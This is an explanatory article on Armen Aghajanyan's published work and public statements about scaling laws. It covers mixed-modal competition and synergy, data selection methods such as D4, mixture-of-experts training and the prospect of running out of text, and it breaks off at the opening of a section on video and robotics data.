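# Armen Aghajanyan's public views on scaling laws and their limits

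## Aghajanyan's work and the scaling laws it builds on

Armen Aghajanyan is a machine-learning researcher who worked for nearly six years at FAIR, Meta's basic-research laboratory, and in 2024 co-founded Perceptron AI, a company that builds models for understanding video and the physical world. Much of Aghajanyan's published work since 2022 concerns mixed-modal models, which are single neural networks that learn from several kinds of data, or modalities, such as text, code, images and speech. This work also relates to scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data, or both.

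Scaling laws gave AI companies a reason to expect that larger models would be better before paying to train them. Researchers disagree about how long this expectation will hold and what a lab should do when it runs out of good text. Aghajanyan's work is mostly relevant to the shortage of text, because a model that also learns from images, speech and video has more data available.

### From CM3 to Perceptron

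Aghajanyan worked at Microsoft before Meta. The relevant research starts in January 2022 with CM3, a model that Aghajanyan and FAIR colleagues trained on web documents containing both text and images. An ordinary language model learns to predict each token, a small unit of text, image or sound, from the tokens before it. The CM3 team moved stretches of each document to the end, so the model learned to fill a gap using the material on both sides. Because this training is not strictly left to right, the model can also produce text and images in an order that its training documents never used.

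A year later, *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same training method in more than 250 experiments to study when training on two modalities together helps and when it hurts. The code and molecule data came from earlier projects Aghajanyan had co-authored. The team also checked whether CM3's unusual training changed the scaling curves and found that it hardly did. On text, the two fitted exponents were 0.18 and 0.22 with CM3's method and 0.17 and 0.23 with the ordinary one.

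Chameleon, a family of Meta models, followed in May 2024. The models handle text and images as one stream of tokens from the start of training, a design known as early fusion. MoMa, a July 2024 paper Aghajanyan co-wrote, explores more efficient ways to train such models. Perceptron AI says Aghajanyan and Akshat Shrivastava, another FAIR researcher, founded it in November 2024, though VentureBeat found a Washington State corporate filing from October 9 of that year that lists both names. VentureBeat describes Perceptron's thesis as an extension of the Meta work to video and other sensory streams.

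### What the formula means

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average penalty for giving too little probability to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to interpret. A model with a perplexity of 7 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

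In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models and plotted their losses. According to the explainer *Scaling laws*, the loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the number of training tokens and the computation used. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and each doubling of one of these quantities reduces the loss by the same proportion. Joel Hestness and colleagues had seen the pattern in 2017, but Kaplan's team followed it to much larger models. Until then most researchers had looked to new architectures for progress, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), and both Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei have credited the scaling laws with leading them to build ever larger systems.

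Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put size and data into a single formula in 2022. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their advice, and Aghajanyan's team adopted it for each single modality:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because the training data is finite. Researchers find the five constants by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to their losses.

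Because the terms add, neither model size nor data can substitute for the other indefinitely. If D is fixed, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model becomes. When data is short, the loss therefore levels off well above E, even as larger models take more compute to train.

### Dividing a budget between size and data

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's team advised putting most of any extra computation into size, so that a laboratory with ten times the budget would build a model about five times larger and train it on about twice as many tokens. Hoffmann's team concluded that size and data should grow equally, each by a little over three times for the same increase in budget.

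The formula shows why. For a given amount of computation C, the N that minimizes the loss grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both N and D grow as the square root of C. Hoffmann's fitted values for text were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give powers of 0.45 for size and 0.55 for data. The exponents in Aghajanyan's paper give 0.55 for size and 0.45 for data. Both splits are close to even and far from Kaplan's.

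DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used a similar amount of computation but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With Hoffmann's constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 1.99, of which 1.69 is the floor, 0.05 the penalty for size and 0.25 the penalty for data. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data, and Chinchilla did beat it across a wide range of tests.

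This revision also prompted much of the worry about running out of text. A thousandfold increase in computation would need six or seven times as much text under Kaplan's advice, but more than thirty times as much with an even split.

### Why the returns are slow

With an exponent of 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21%, and halving that penalty takes almost eight times the parameters. Halving the data penalty, at β = 0.28, takes about twelve times the tokens. If parameters and tokens grow in the best proportion, halving the whole avoidable loss takes around 90 times the computation, and halving it again takes another 90 times. For Chinchilla, the first halving would lower the loss from 1.94 to about 1.81, or the perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1.

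Small differences in the exponent greatly change the computation required. With the text exponents in Aghajanyan's paper, the same halving of avoidable loss would take about 1,100 times the computation. The exponents also vary by modality, so halving the size penalty takes about 6.5 times the parameters for code, 47 times for text and 200 times for images.

Aghajanyan and colleagues call their text coefficients similar to Chinchilla's and attribute any differences to the dataset. That is generous, since their α of 0.18 is about half of Chinchilla's 0.34. The constants are also odd. For 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the fitted text formula gives a loss of about 18, whereas a model guessing blindly among the 65,536 entries of the team's vocabulary would have a loss of only 11. Fitting perplexity instead of loss could explain the 18, but not the fitted floor of 0.16 for code,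 since perplexity can't be below 1. These numbers are safer to use for comparing modalities within the paper, where the fitting procedure was the same throughout, because comparing them with another team's exponents could easily mislead.

### Where people part

A fitted curve is not guaranteed to continue past the last data point. Phillip Isola, introducing scaling laws to a class at MIT, warned that they were recent empirical results that might not stand the test of time. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) suggests how a curve might bend. How faithfully a model captures its training data depends on its capacity, on whether signals pass cleanly through the network, and on how well the training algorithm can work the data into the parameters. On this account, extra parameters help only while the network and the training algorithm can make use of them. The main argument for expecting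 the pattern to continue is that it has held across many orders of magnitude, including since 2020, when a laboratory that expected it to fail would have been wrong.

The argument intensified in late 2024, when press reports said scaling was "hitting a wall" because new, larger models were gaining less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had. The disagreement was partly about different quantities. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* held that scaling was still working technically while improvement for users was slowing, and that these were compatible because a scaling law relates computation to loss, which need not track usefulness. This seems right. A fall in perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1 might bring a valuable new ability or nothing that a user would notice, and the scaling law doesn't predict which. It also doesn't cover computation spent after training, for instance on longer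 reasoning, which gave laboratories another way to improve their systems just as the argument about pretraining peaked.

People also disagree about which input will run out first. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. Halving the data penalty requires a twelvefold increase in data, which at that pace takes a little under two years, but a laboratory starting from 20 trillion tokens would then need 240 trillion. Computation is also limited by chips, electricity and money. Epoch AI examined in August 2024 whether scaling could continue through 2030 and, according to the reference page *Scaling Laws*, concluded that it could. That conclusion covers whether companies can keep supplying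 the inputs, but not how much models will improve as a result.

The formula also treats all tokens as equally useful, so it may overstate how serious a data shortage would be. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. They attributed a 12-fold gain in efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better model designs. If a trillion better-chosen tokens can train a model as well as several trillion ordinary ones, when text "runs out" depends partly on how well people select their data.

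Training on other modalities is the remaining way around the shortage of text, and the one most closely linked with Aghajanyan's name. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, found that models trained on all their modalities from the start follow scaling laws much like those for language alone. The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video* reports a 2026 study by FAIR and New York University in which one model learned text, images and video without interference between them, although vision and language scaled differently. These results show that scaling laws exist for mixed data. But video eases the text shortage only if training on it also lowers the model's loss on text or improves its reasoning, rather than just making the model better at video.

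### What Aghajanyan has said, and where

The public record of Aghajanyan's views consists of posts on X, press reports of those posts, papers with many authors, and company documents. Few of the posts on scaling can be read in full, and none of the readable posts or talks shows Aghajanyan taking a side in the late 2024 argument over pretraining. The podcast interview about the 2023 paper, TWIML AI's *Scaling Multi-Modal Generative AI with Luke Zettlemoyer* (2023), was with a co-author.

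Aghajanyan came closest to a general statement on scaling when Chameleon was released. The Decoder's *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images* paraphrases Aghajanyan as saying that the model was a first instalment of what Meta would publish on "the next paradigm of scale", and that the future belongs to early-fusion models. Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* quotes a post from the same month in which Aghajanyan wrote that the models had finished training five months earlier and that the team had "progressed significantly since then". Someone who expected scaling to stop producing gains would be unlikely to talk about its next paradigm, so the remark is fair evidence of optimism about scaling mixed-modal models. It is weak evidence about text-only scaling, because "next" could mean that such scaling was nearly exhausted or merely that something better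 had come along, and a post announcing a new model is an unlikely place to express doubts.

The 2023 paper is more guarded. Its introduction says that adding data, computation or parameters "typically improves model quality", but leaves open how far scale alone can overcome the competition between modalities. The paper has ten authors, with Aghajanyan and Lili Yu marked as equal contributors, and nobody outside the team can tell whose caution it reflects. Aghajanyan was willing to sign it, but may have believed more than it says or held the same views with fewer reservations.

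Company statements reflect one person's views more directly, but they are also less disinterested. "We built Perceptron to make the physical world legible to AI systems," Aghajanyan said in the company's May 2026 press release for a model that it sells by the token. He therefore has a commercial reason to speak well of learning from video. Still, CM3 and the 2023 paper came out well before the company existed, so his interest in mixed-modal models, at least, predates the product.

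## Whether one model gains from learning several kinds of data

The 2023 mixed-modal paper contains Aghajanyan's most detailed position on training one model on several kinds of data, which is that two modalities interfere with each other in a small model but help each other in a model that is large enough and has seen enough data. The paper is co-authored, but its credits say that Aghajanyan proposed the idea, ran all the training and scaling-law research, and was the "primary writing author", so it is reasonable to read it as what he thought in January 2023.

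### How the team measured competition

Aghajanyan and colleagues treated two datasets as different modalities if a model trained on one had a perplexity more than three times as high on the other as on its own data. Under this rule, code and text are separate modalities, even though both consist of typed characters. The team chose seven modalities: text, code, images, speech, molecules (written as strings of symbols), images with captions, and speech with transcripts. They converted each image into 1,024 tokens and each second of speech into 50, all from one shared vocabulary.

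The team trained models of seven sizes for each modality, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens. They then trained models on seven pairs of modalities, such as speech with text and code with text, taking half the tokens from each modality. A final test used models of up to 30 billion parameters. No run used the same document twice.

Some kinds of data benefit much more from added parameters than others, so a model large enough for code may still be too small for images. Multiplying the parameter count by ten cuts the part of the loss due to limited model size by 57% for code (α = 0.37) but by only 26% for images (α = 0.13).

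Two modalities compete, in the paper's sense, if one model trained on both does worse on average than two separate models of the same size, each trained on the joint model's tokens from one modality. If the joint model does better, the modalities have synergy. This standard is demanding because the two separate models have twice as many parameters between them, for the same total training computation. A joint model that does slightly worse may still suit a company that would rather run one model than two.

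### The competition barrier

For two modalities trained together, the team's law is:

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

The first part is the average loss of the two separate models. C is the most that loss can fall because of what the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms add loss because one model has to fit both modalities into a finite network (A/N^α) and learn both from finite data (B/(D₁ + D₂)^β). A, B, α and β here are specific to the pair and differ from the constants for either modality alone.

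The joint model wins when C is greater than the two costs together. Both costs shrink as the model and its data grow, while C stays fixed, so any pair with a positive C must gain eventually. The competition barrier is where the two sides are equal:

C = A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

This threshold is a curve that depends on both model size and the amount of data. A model with fewer than (A/C)^(1/α) parameters can't cross it with any amount of training data, because the size term alone exceeds C. Above that size, more data can make up for a smaller model.

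The team then looked for the point on the curve that takes the least training computation. At that point, the size term equals C × β/(α+β) and the data term equals C × α/(α+β). If the exponents are equal, each term cancels half of the possible gain. For speech and text, the team's constants put this point at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens.

The runs also suggested why size should help. Average perplexity fell smoothly in the mixed models, but perplexity on individual modalities often stalled. One 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text made no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps. Larger models stalled less, which the team attributes to their having enough capacity to improve on both modalities at once. Researchers had already seen something similar with languages. A model that learns many of them can get worse at each, and making it larger reduces this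 effect.

### One crossing

To test the prediction, the team took the nearest standard design, with 30 billion parameters, and trained versions on speech, on text and on both, using 50 billion tokens. The joint model beat the average of the separate ones. (The caption of the plot gives a ratio below 1 as the sign of success. With the separate models' average on top, a gain should push the ratio above 1, so the caption is probably a slip.)

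This test was risky because the model was over four times larger than any used in the fit. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that most reported no meaningful validation of their laws. They count the 2023 paper among those that did.

But the test covered only one pair, speech and text, mixed equally. The fitted runs for that pair stopped at 6.7 billion parameters, so the test result would also have fit a barrier at 10 or 20 billion. The paper has no comparable test for the other six pairs and no table of the constants for any pair, so an outsider can't recompute the barrier.

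There are also reasons to doubt the precision of 28.35 billion. Li and colleagues refitted scaling laws to three collections of training runs and found that every choice they varied affected the result, including the learning rates, the starting guesses for the constants and whether the largest models were in the fit. The 2023 team had to estimate B, β and part of C from only three token budgets, which is about the minimum. They also changed one setting of Hoffmann's fitting method because the law otherwise failed to generalize to held-out data, which was sensible but means that the results influenced their choice of method.

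A small error in the fitted C moves the crossing a lot. Suppose both exponents for a pair are 0.3 and the true C is 10% lower than the fitted one. The crossing that takes the least computation then needs 42% more parameters and 42% more tokens, or about twice the computation. The test is therefore good evidence that speech and text can stop competing somewhere around this scale, though the exact point is much less certain.

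### What the printed constants measure

For a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the preprint's text constants give an implausible loss of about 18. As a perplexity, 18 would be unremarkable, corresponding to a loss of 2.9. The image constants give about 53 at the same scale, which is even less believable as a loss.

The preprint's printed fitting equation supports this reading. It compares the logarithm of the formula with the measured loss, whereas Hoffmann's method compares it with the logarithm of the measured loss. Fitting the equation as printed therefore gives a formula whose value is the exponential of the loss, which is perplexity.

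The perplexity reading is an inference, and there is some evidence against it. Li and colleagues list the 2023 fit as using the logarithm of the loss, and Luke Zettlemoyer co-wrote both papers. The code floor of 0.16 is also too low for any perplexity. However, that floor is an extrapolation to infinite size and data. Within the range of the experiments, the code constants give a believable perplexity for code, 1.7 at 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. On balance, perplexity seems the more likely reading.

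Using perplexity instead of loss could move the competition barrier, because average perplexity and average loss can change in opposite directions. Suppose separate models have perplexities of 20 on text and 4 on speech, and a joint model has 19 and 4.4. Average perplexity falls from 12 to 11.7, so the modalities seem to help each other. Average loss rises from 2.19 to 2.21, so they seem to compete. The description of the 30-billion-parameter test refers to perplexity.

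### Whether the gain can last

C is the most questionable part of the law. It implies that a joint model with unlimited size and data would reach a loss below the average of the two separate models' floors. But the speech in the speech and text pair was unlabelled audio with no link to the text corpus, and hours of unlabelled podcasts can't make the next word of an unrelated web page more predictable than unlimited text already would.

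Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) leave C out of their law in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* for this reason. They would restore C if they were measuring the joint prediction of paired data, because a caption carries information about its picture.

The objection doesn't refute the 2023 result, because no laboratory has unlimited text, and speech could still teach a model things about language that its limited text did not. But the objection counts against the team's expectation that further scaling would probably improve the synergy. If speech helps by supplying what the text lacks, it should help less as the text covers more.

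Pairing also matters when an answer depends on both modalities. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained small classifiers to predict four digits from an image and an audio clip. A model could get the first three digits from a single modality, but the fourth was the last digit of the sum of a number in the image and a number in the audio. Extra unpaired images and clips reduced errors on the first three digits but never on the fourth. The models began to learn the fourth only after about 2,900 distinct pairs.

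Ma and Narayanan also adapted six existing laws to account for pairing. Their version of Aghajanyan's law was the most accurate of the six, but its average error in predicting fully paired runs was 10.4%, compared with 3.2% for the best of their new laws. These results come from small classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to a 30-billion-parameter generative model. The reasoning should still apply, because separate text and video, however much there is, can't teach a model a fact that exists only in their combination.

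### What later experiments found

Khandelwal and colleagues, again including Zettlemoyer, ran the closest study to a successor. They trained 268 sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, on text, images and audio. The models had between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters. Their law measures how each kind of data affects each of the others, while the 2023 law has a single interaction for each pair.

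Text and images interfered with each other. The fitted constants imply that, in an even mix of the two, text tokens are worth 24% less and parameters 21% less for learning text. That raises the avoidable part of the text loss by 8% to 10%. Audio had no reliable effect on text or images, but the model learned audio much less well when it was mixed with them. If audio is a tenth of the training mix, the model learns it as if the model had only 19% of its parameters.

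In this law, as in Aghajanyan's, the penalty for sharing capacity shrinks as models grow. Only Aghajanyan's law predicts that growth eventually produces a gain, but the newer study can't really settle whether it does. Its largest fitted model had well under 28 billion parameters. Its formula also lacks C, so a harmful interaction stays harmful at every scale, and extrapolating the formula can't reveal a crossing from harm to gain.

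When the team separated understanding images from generating them, text helped understanding (a coefficient of +0.40) and hurt generation (−0.72). This may explain much of the disagreement about whether modalities help each other. The 2023 models had to predict image tokens as well as text, which is the harder case for sharing. A model built to describe video but not generate it may face much less competition between modalities than the 2023 law would suggest.

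Other results are more favourable. The abstract of *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), the FAIR and New York University study, reports that visual and language data are complementary and produce synergy on later tasks. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on mixed speech and text performed far better than speech-only scaling laws predict. That gain was in speech, however, and a laboratory short of text needs other kinds of data to improve performance on text.

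### Joining separately trained parts

Many researchers avoid most of this problem through late fusion, in which they train an image encoder and a language model separately and then connect them. The language model learns from text before it processes any images, and the encoder can be one that someone else has already trained.

Shukor and colleagues at Apple compared early and late fusion across 457 models. When they trained everything from scratch, the two improved at almost the same rate as computation increased. Loss scaled as computation to the power −0.0492 for early fusion and −0.0494 for late fusion. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, needed fewer parameters and used less memory. After further training on visual tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter early-fusion model averaged 47.6% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for the equivalent late-fusion model. Late fusion therefore has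 no inherent advantage, and early fusion has only a small one.

The comparison changes when a language model and an image encoder have already been trained. The Apple team also started some models from a language model trained on over 2 trillion tokens. A model trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text and images. When the late-fusion model also started with a trained image encoder, captions became the harder gap to close. A laboratory that already has both components therefore has a good reason to combine them, but one starting from nothing has less reason because it would have to do the earlier training too.

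None of this shows that images made the models better at text, since the Apple comparison was between two kinds of multimodal model. One side experiment suggests the opposite at small scale. Models with about 1.6 billion parameters got worse at text when higher image resolution increased the number of image tokens. The 2023 law would predict competition between images and text at that size.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) more directly supports Aghajanyan's preference for mixing from the start. Models trained on language and vision together throughout reached higher language accuracy than models trained only on language for the first 60% of the run. But this study, too, compared early mixing with adding vision late, not with leaving it out. It also found that synergy depends on the design, and that the modalities should share the attention layers, which relate tokens to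 one another, but have separate feed-forward layers, which process each token individually.

Aghajanyan presented Chameleon, a family of early-fusion models, as the start of a new paradigm, but it also shows the approach's drawbacks in practice. The 2023 team had found that sudden spikes in the training signal became more common in larger models and in pairs of data types that competed more strongly. This complicates their law's remedy for competition, which is to use a larger model. Chameleon's training was unstable too, and Khandelwal and colleagues borrowed one of its remedies, QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers inside the attention layers. They also describe architectures like Chameleon as needing disproportionately large amounts of text to maintain performance. If that is right, early fusion at Chameleon's scale did little to relieve a shortage of text, because adding images increased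 the amount of text the model needed.

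## How far better text data and cheaper training can go

A lab short of text can also try to get more out of the text it has, or use less compute for each training step. Aghajanyan co-wrote four papers relevant to these options between 2022 and 2024. Together, they support the view that a scaling curve describes one way of choosing data and one model design, so changing either can move the curve.

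That view comes from co-authored papers. Aghajanyan doesn't discuss data quality, a shortage of text, or synthetic data (text written by a model) in any accessible post or talk. The closest personal remark is about the price of using a model. In Perceptron AI's May 2026 press release, Aghajanyan said that the cost of the best visual AI had been "out of reach for most industrial and consumer applications".

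### How much text is left

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.28 gives a rough estimate of how much the remaining text would help. A laboratory that now trains on 20 trillion tokens would cut its data penalty by 53% if it used all 300 trillion. Halving the penalty again would take about 3,600 trillion tokens, which is more text than exists.

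People disagree more about what happens when the stock of text runs out than about how large it is. The 2026 study by FAIR and New York University treats good text as finite and quickly running out, according to The Decoder. But Pablo Villalobos, lead author of the Epoch AI estimate, told *Nature*, "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Companies had already turned to private data and deals with publishers. *Position*, the 2024 conference version of the estimate, also suggests using synthetic data and learning from fields where data is plentiful.

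The 300 trillion figure already accounts for text quality and some repetition, so adding the gains from filtering and reuse to it risks counting them twice.

### Choosing documents with D4

*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023), on which Aghajanyan is the third of four authors, argues for choosing data more carefully, partly because the field is "fast approaching the limits of available human-generated text data". This is the closest thing on record to a statement by him about text running out, though the paper takes the point from an earlier Epoch AI estimate and doesn't defend it.

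The team started from a public archive of web pages. Standard software had already removed near-identical copies, but plenty of repetition remained. Some groups of pages were advertisements for Nike shoes, computer-generated from one template with just enough changes that the software missed them.

D4 first uses a small language model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places documents with similar content close together. It groups the embeddings into clusters and removes surplus documents whose embeddings are nearly identical, which leaves about 75% of the documents. D4 then clusters these again, because the duplicates had distorted the first grouping, and discards the documents nearest the centre of each cluster. These are the most typical documents, so removing them leaves a more varied collection. In the main experiments, one document in four remained after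 both steps.

A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens selected by D4 matched the perplexity of one trained on randomly chosen text after about 20% fewer training steps. By the end of training, it was also about 2% more accurate across 16 tasks. The shorter training saved 4,300 hours of processor time, but creating the embeddings took 888, which reduced the net saving to about 16%.

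Selecting better data helps, but the gain is small compared with the data shortage. If 80 billion selected tokens train a model as well as 100 billion random ones, Chinchilla's exponent implies a data penalty about 6% lower than with 80 billion random tokens. Datasets that double every six months grow by about 25% in two months, which provides the same gain.

The gain also depends on the text used to measure it. D4 made perplexity worse on held-out ordinary web pages but improved it on most other text. Tirumala and colleagues explain that the web pages closely resembled the training data, so they were a poor test of how a model handles unfamiliar text. Perplexity on instructions and answers tracked task accuracy better, which supports this explanation.

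The experiment on repetition bears most directly on scarcity. The team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens each, some of them repeated (lower perplexity is better):

| Training text | Perplexity on non-web text | Perplexity on instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion random tokens, used once | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| 20 billion random tokens, used twice | 16.39 | 14.37 |
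| 20 billion tokens chosen by D4, used twice | 16.10 | 13.85 |

Repeating well-chosen text therefore beat adding random new text. But the paper is unclear about how scarce the text was. Its main text describes a pool of 40 billion tokens, but according to a caption for the same comparison, each method kept a quarter of its source, which would make the pool 80 billion. With the larger pool, D4 would have had more to choose from than a laboratory that had run out of text.

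Two passes are also a mild test of repeating text. The paper cites a result that loss starts to worsen after about four passes over randomly chosen text. Even if four passes were as good as having four times as much text, the data penalty would fall by only about a third.

### Pruning by rule, and what larger models retain

In *Text Quality-Based Pruning for Efficient Training of Language Models*, Sharma, Padthe and colleagues (2024) tried a selection method that needs less compute. Aghajanyan is the ninth of eleven authors. The method scores each line of text with 14 rules on features such as length, repeated words and grammar. The team weighted each rule by how much an existing model's perplexity fell when they tested it only on text that passed the rule. A document's score is the average of its lines' scores, with longer lines counting for more.

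Removing the lowest-scoring 40% of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, raised average accuracy on 14 tasks by 0.9 percentage points and shortened training by 42%. On Wikipedia, removing 20% worked best and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. The models were very small, most with 125 to 160 million parameters, and their perplexity on unpruned text rose as the team removed more data. The rules also favour text that is easy to predict, whereas D4 removes the most typical documents. Both methods helped, so "quality" is probably not a single property that a laboratory can maximize.

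Selection suits a laboratory that has more text than it has the compute to train on. A laboratory that already uses all its good text would have fewer tokens after pruning and would have to repeat them, so it matters how well large models learn from repeated text.

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022), which lists Aghajanyan last of four authors, offers some indirect evidence. The researchers trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction given the surrounding text. On a 103-million-token set of Wikipedia articles, larger models needed fewer passes to memorize 90% of the text. They also memorized more of it before overfitting, the point at which perplexity on held-out text begins to rise.

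In another test, the team trained a model once on a new batch of text and then went back to the original data. The share of the batch that the model could still predict fell quickly and then levelled off, and it levelled off higher in larger models.

The paper draws no conclusion about reusing scarce data. Its results suggest that memorizing text does not in itself harm a model, so some repetition may be acceptable. But if a larger model learns more from each pass, it probably gains less from the next. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize* describes later research that is less encouraging. That research found that models memorize until they reach a maximum capacity and only then start to generalize. A very large model trained on a small, repeated dataset might never reach that point. The 2022 measure also counts every correct guess as memorization, including words that anyone could predict.

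### Separate experts for text and images

*MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava et al., 2024) instead reduces the compute needed for training. Aghajanyan is one of its three joint first authors, so it is better evidence of his own interests than the pruning paper. The team started from Chameleon's design and replaced the single feed-forward block in each layer with eight blocks of the same size, called experts, four for text and four for images. Each token goes to the group for its modality, and a learned router then assigns it within that group. All tokens still share the attention layers, so the model can relate a picture to the words around it.

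Each expert processes a fixed share of the tokens. This lets a model with 7.1 billion parameters use about as much computation per token as a dense model, which uses all its parameters every time, with 1.4 billion. The team trained several designs on a trillion tokens and measured how many times less computation each needed to match the dense model's training loss:

| Design | Overall | Text | Images |
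|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts shared by both modalities | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Four text and four image experts | 3.7 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Separate experts, with some tokens skipping layers | 4.2 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

Separating the experts helped with images and slightly hurt text. Models with separate experts processed 17% fewer tokens per second than the dense model, while those with shared experts processed 9% fewer. Those speeds come from a smaller model, but if they held at this size, separate experts would cut the processor time needed for text by a factor of about 2.2, and shared experts by about 2.7.

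Using the trained model is harder. Training assigns tokens to experts by comparing all the tokens in a batch, including later ones that don't exist yet when the model is generating text. The team had to train extra routers to predict these assignments. The separate experts still worked with the predicted assignments, but the layer-skipping version needed an error rate below 0.5%, which Lin and colleagues call impractical. In use, it performed worse than the simpler model, despite its lower training loss.

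MoMa does little to solve a shortage of text. Its extra experts add parameters without adding much computation, so they reduce the size penalty but not the data penalty. A laboratory with plenty of text and few processors therefore gains more from MoMa than one in the opposite position.

### Whether better data changes the slope

There is a simple argument that data selection can't help for long. Suppose each selected token is worth q ordinary ones. The data penalty becomes B/(qD)^β, which is the old penalty multiplied by q^(−β). This lowers the curve but leaves the exponent unchanged, so each further improvement takes the same proportional increase in tokens as before. If the 12-fold efficiency gain that Patel and Han attribute to better data were equivalent to 12 times the tokens, it would halve the data penalty once. Removing duplicates also can't be repeated on the same data for a further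 gain.

D4's projections fit this argument. The net saving was about 16% at 6.7 billion parameters, and the team estimated 20% at 65 billion and 22% at 175 billion. At least part of that rise comes from data selection taking less compute relative to training as models grow. A much better exponent should have produced savings that kept multiplying with scale.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this far more thoroughly in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. Newsha Ardalani had co-written the 2024 pruning paper, but Aghajanyan did not work on this one. The team made 23 versions of a web dataset by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They trained over 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a separate scaling law to each version of the dataset.

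Every constant in the law changed with the data, including both exponents. This contradicts the strict form of the argument, and also earlier laws that account for quality only by adjusting the number of tokens. When the team removed offensive pages, garbled text and exact duplicates from the least filtered of five datasets, the data exponent worsened from 0.23 to 0.16, so halving the data penalty would take about 85 times as many tokens instead of 20 times. The exponent for model size improved from 0.26 to 0.34.

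These changes nearly cancel out. When size and data grew in the best proportion, the exponent for computation stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 in all five datasets. Most of the benefit came from a lower floor and a lower B, which fell from 1,537 to 157. For a laboratory limited by computation, filtering therefore lowers the curve a great deal without making it steeper, so the sceptics are close to right.

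Even the fall in the data exponent is uncertain. The fitted loss floor for the deduplicated text is 0.05, compared with Chinchilla's 1.69. A floor that low would mean that an ideal model could predict web pages almost perfectly. If the fitted floor is too low, the curve has to be shallower to pass through the same points, which lowers the exponent.

Ardalani and colleagues also project that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the data, would cut the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of 100. D4 saved only 20%, but it started from text that had already been deduplicated. The factor of 100 also depends on a long extrapolation. Even a run combining the study's largest model with its largest dataset would use about a four-thousandth of the computation used to train Meta's Llama 3.1, the study's reference for current scale.

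The ranking of datasets also changed with scale, so the best dataset for a small model was sometimes a worse choice for a large one. This weakens the 2024 pruning result in particular, because a filter chosen using a 125-million-parameter model may not help one with 100 billion parameters.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 400 models and linked slowing returns to redundant data and to a poor balance between model size and data. Their findings give data selection a more lasting role. If a web collection becomes more repetitive as it grows, removing the repetition could stop the scaling curve from bending at large scale, even if it never makes the curve steeper.

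Rewriting is the one approach here that produces additional text. Ardalani and colleagues had a language model turn web pages into questions and answers, and found that mixing these with ordinary pages worked better than using either alone. With one-third rewritten text, the data exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.34 and the size exponent from 0.38 to 0.41, with a believable floor of about 1.4. Both increases help, but halving the data penalty would still take nearly eight times the tokens. Some of the improvement may come from what the rewriting model learned from its own training data, in which case the method partly relies on text that someone else has already used.

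## Video as a new supply of training data, and computation at the time of use

Robotics has a worse data shortage than language modelling because the internet has no comparable supply of recorded robot movements. Companies usually create this data through teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while it records what it sees and does. Each hour of recording requires at least an hour of a person's time and the use of a robot.

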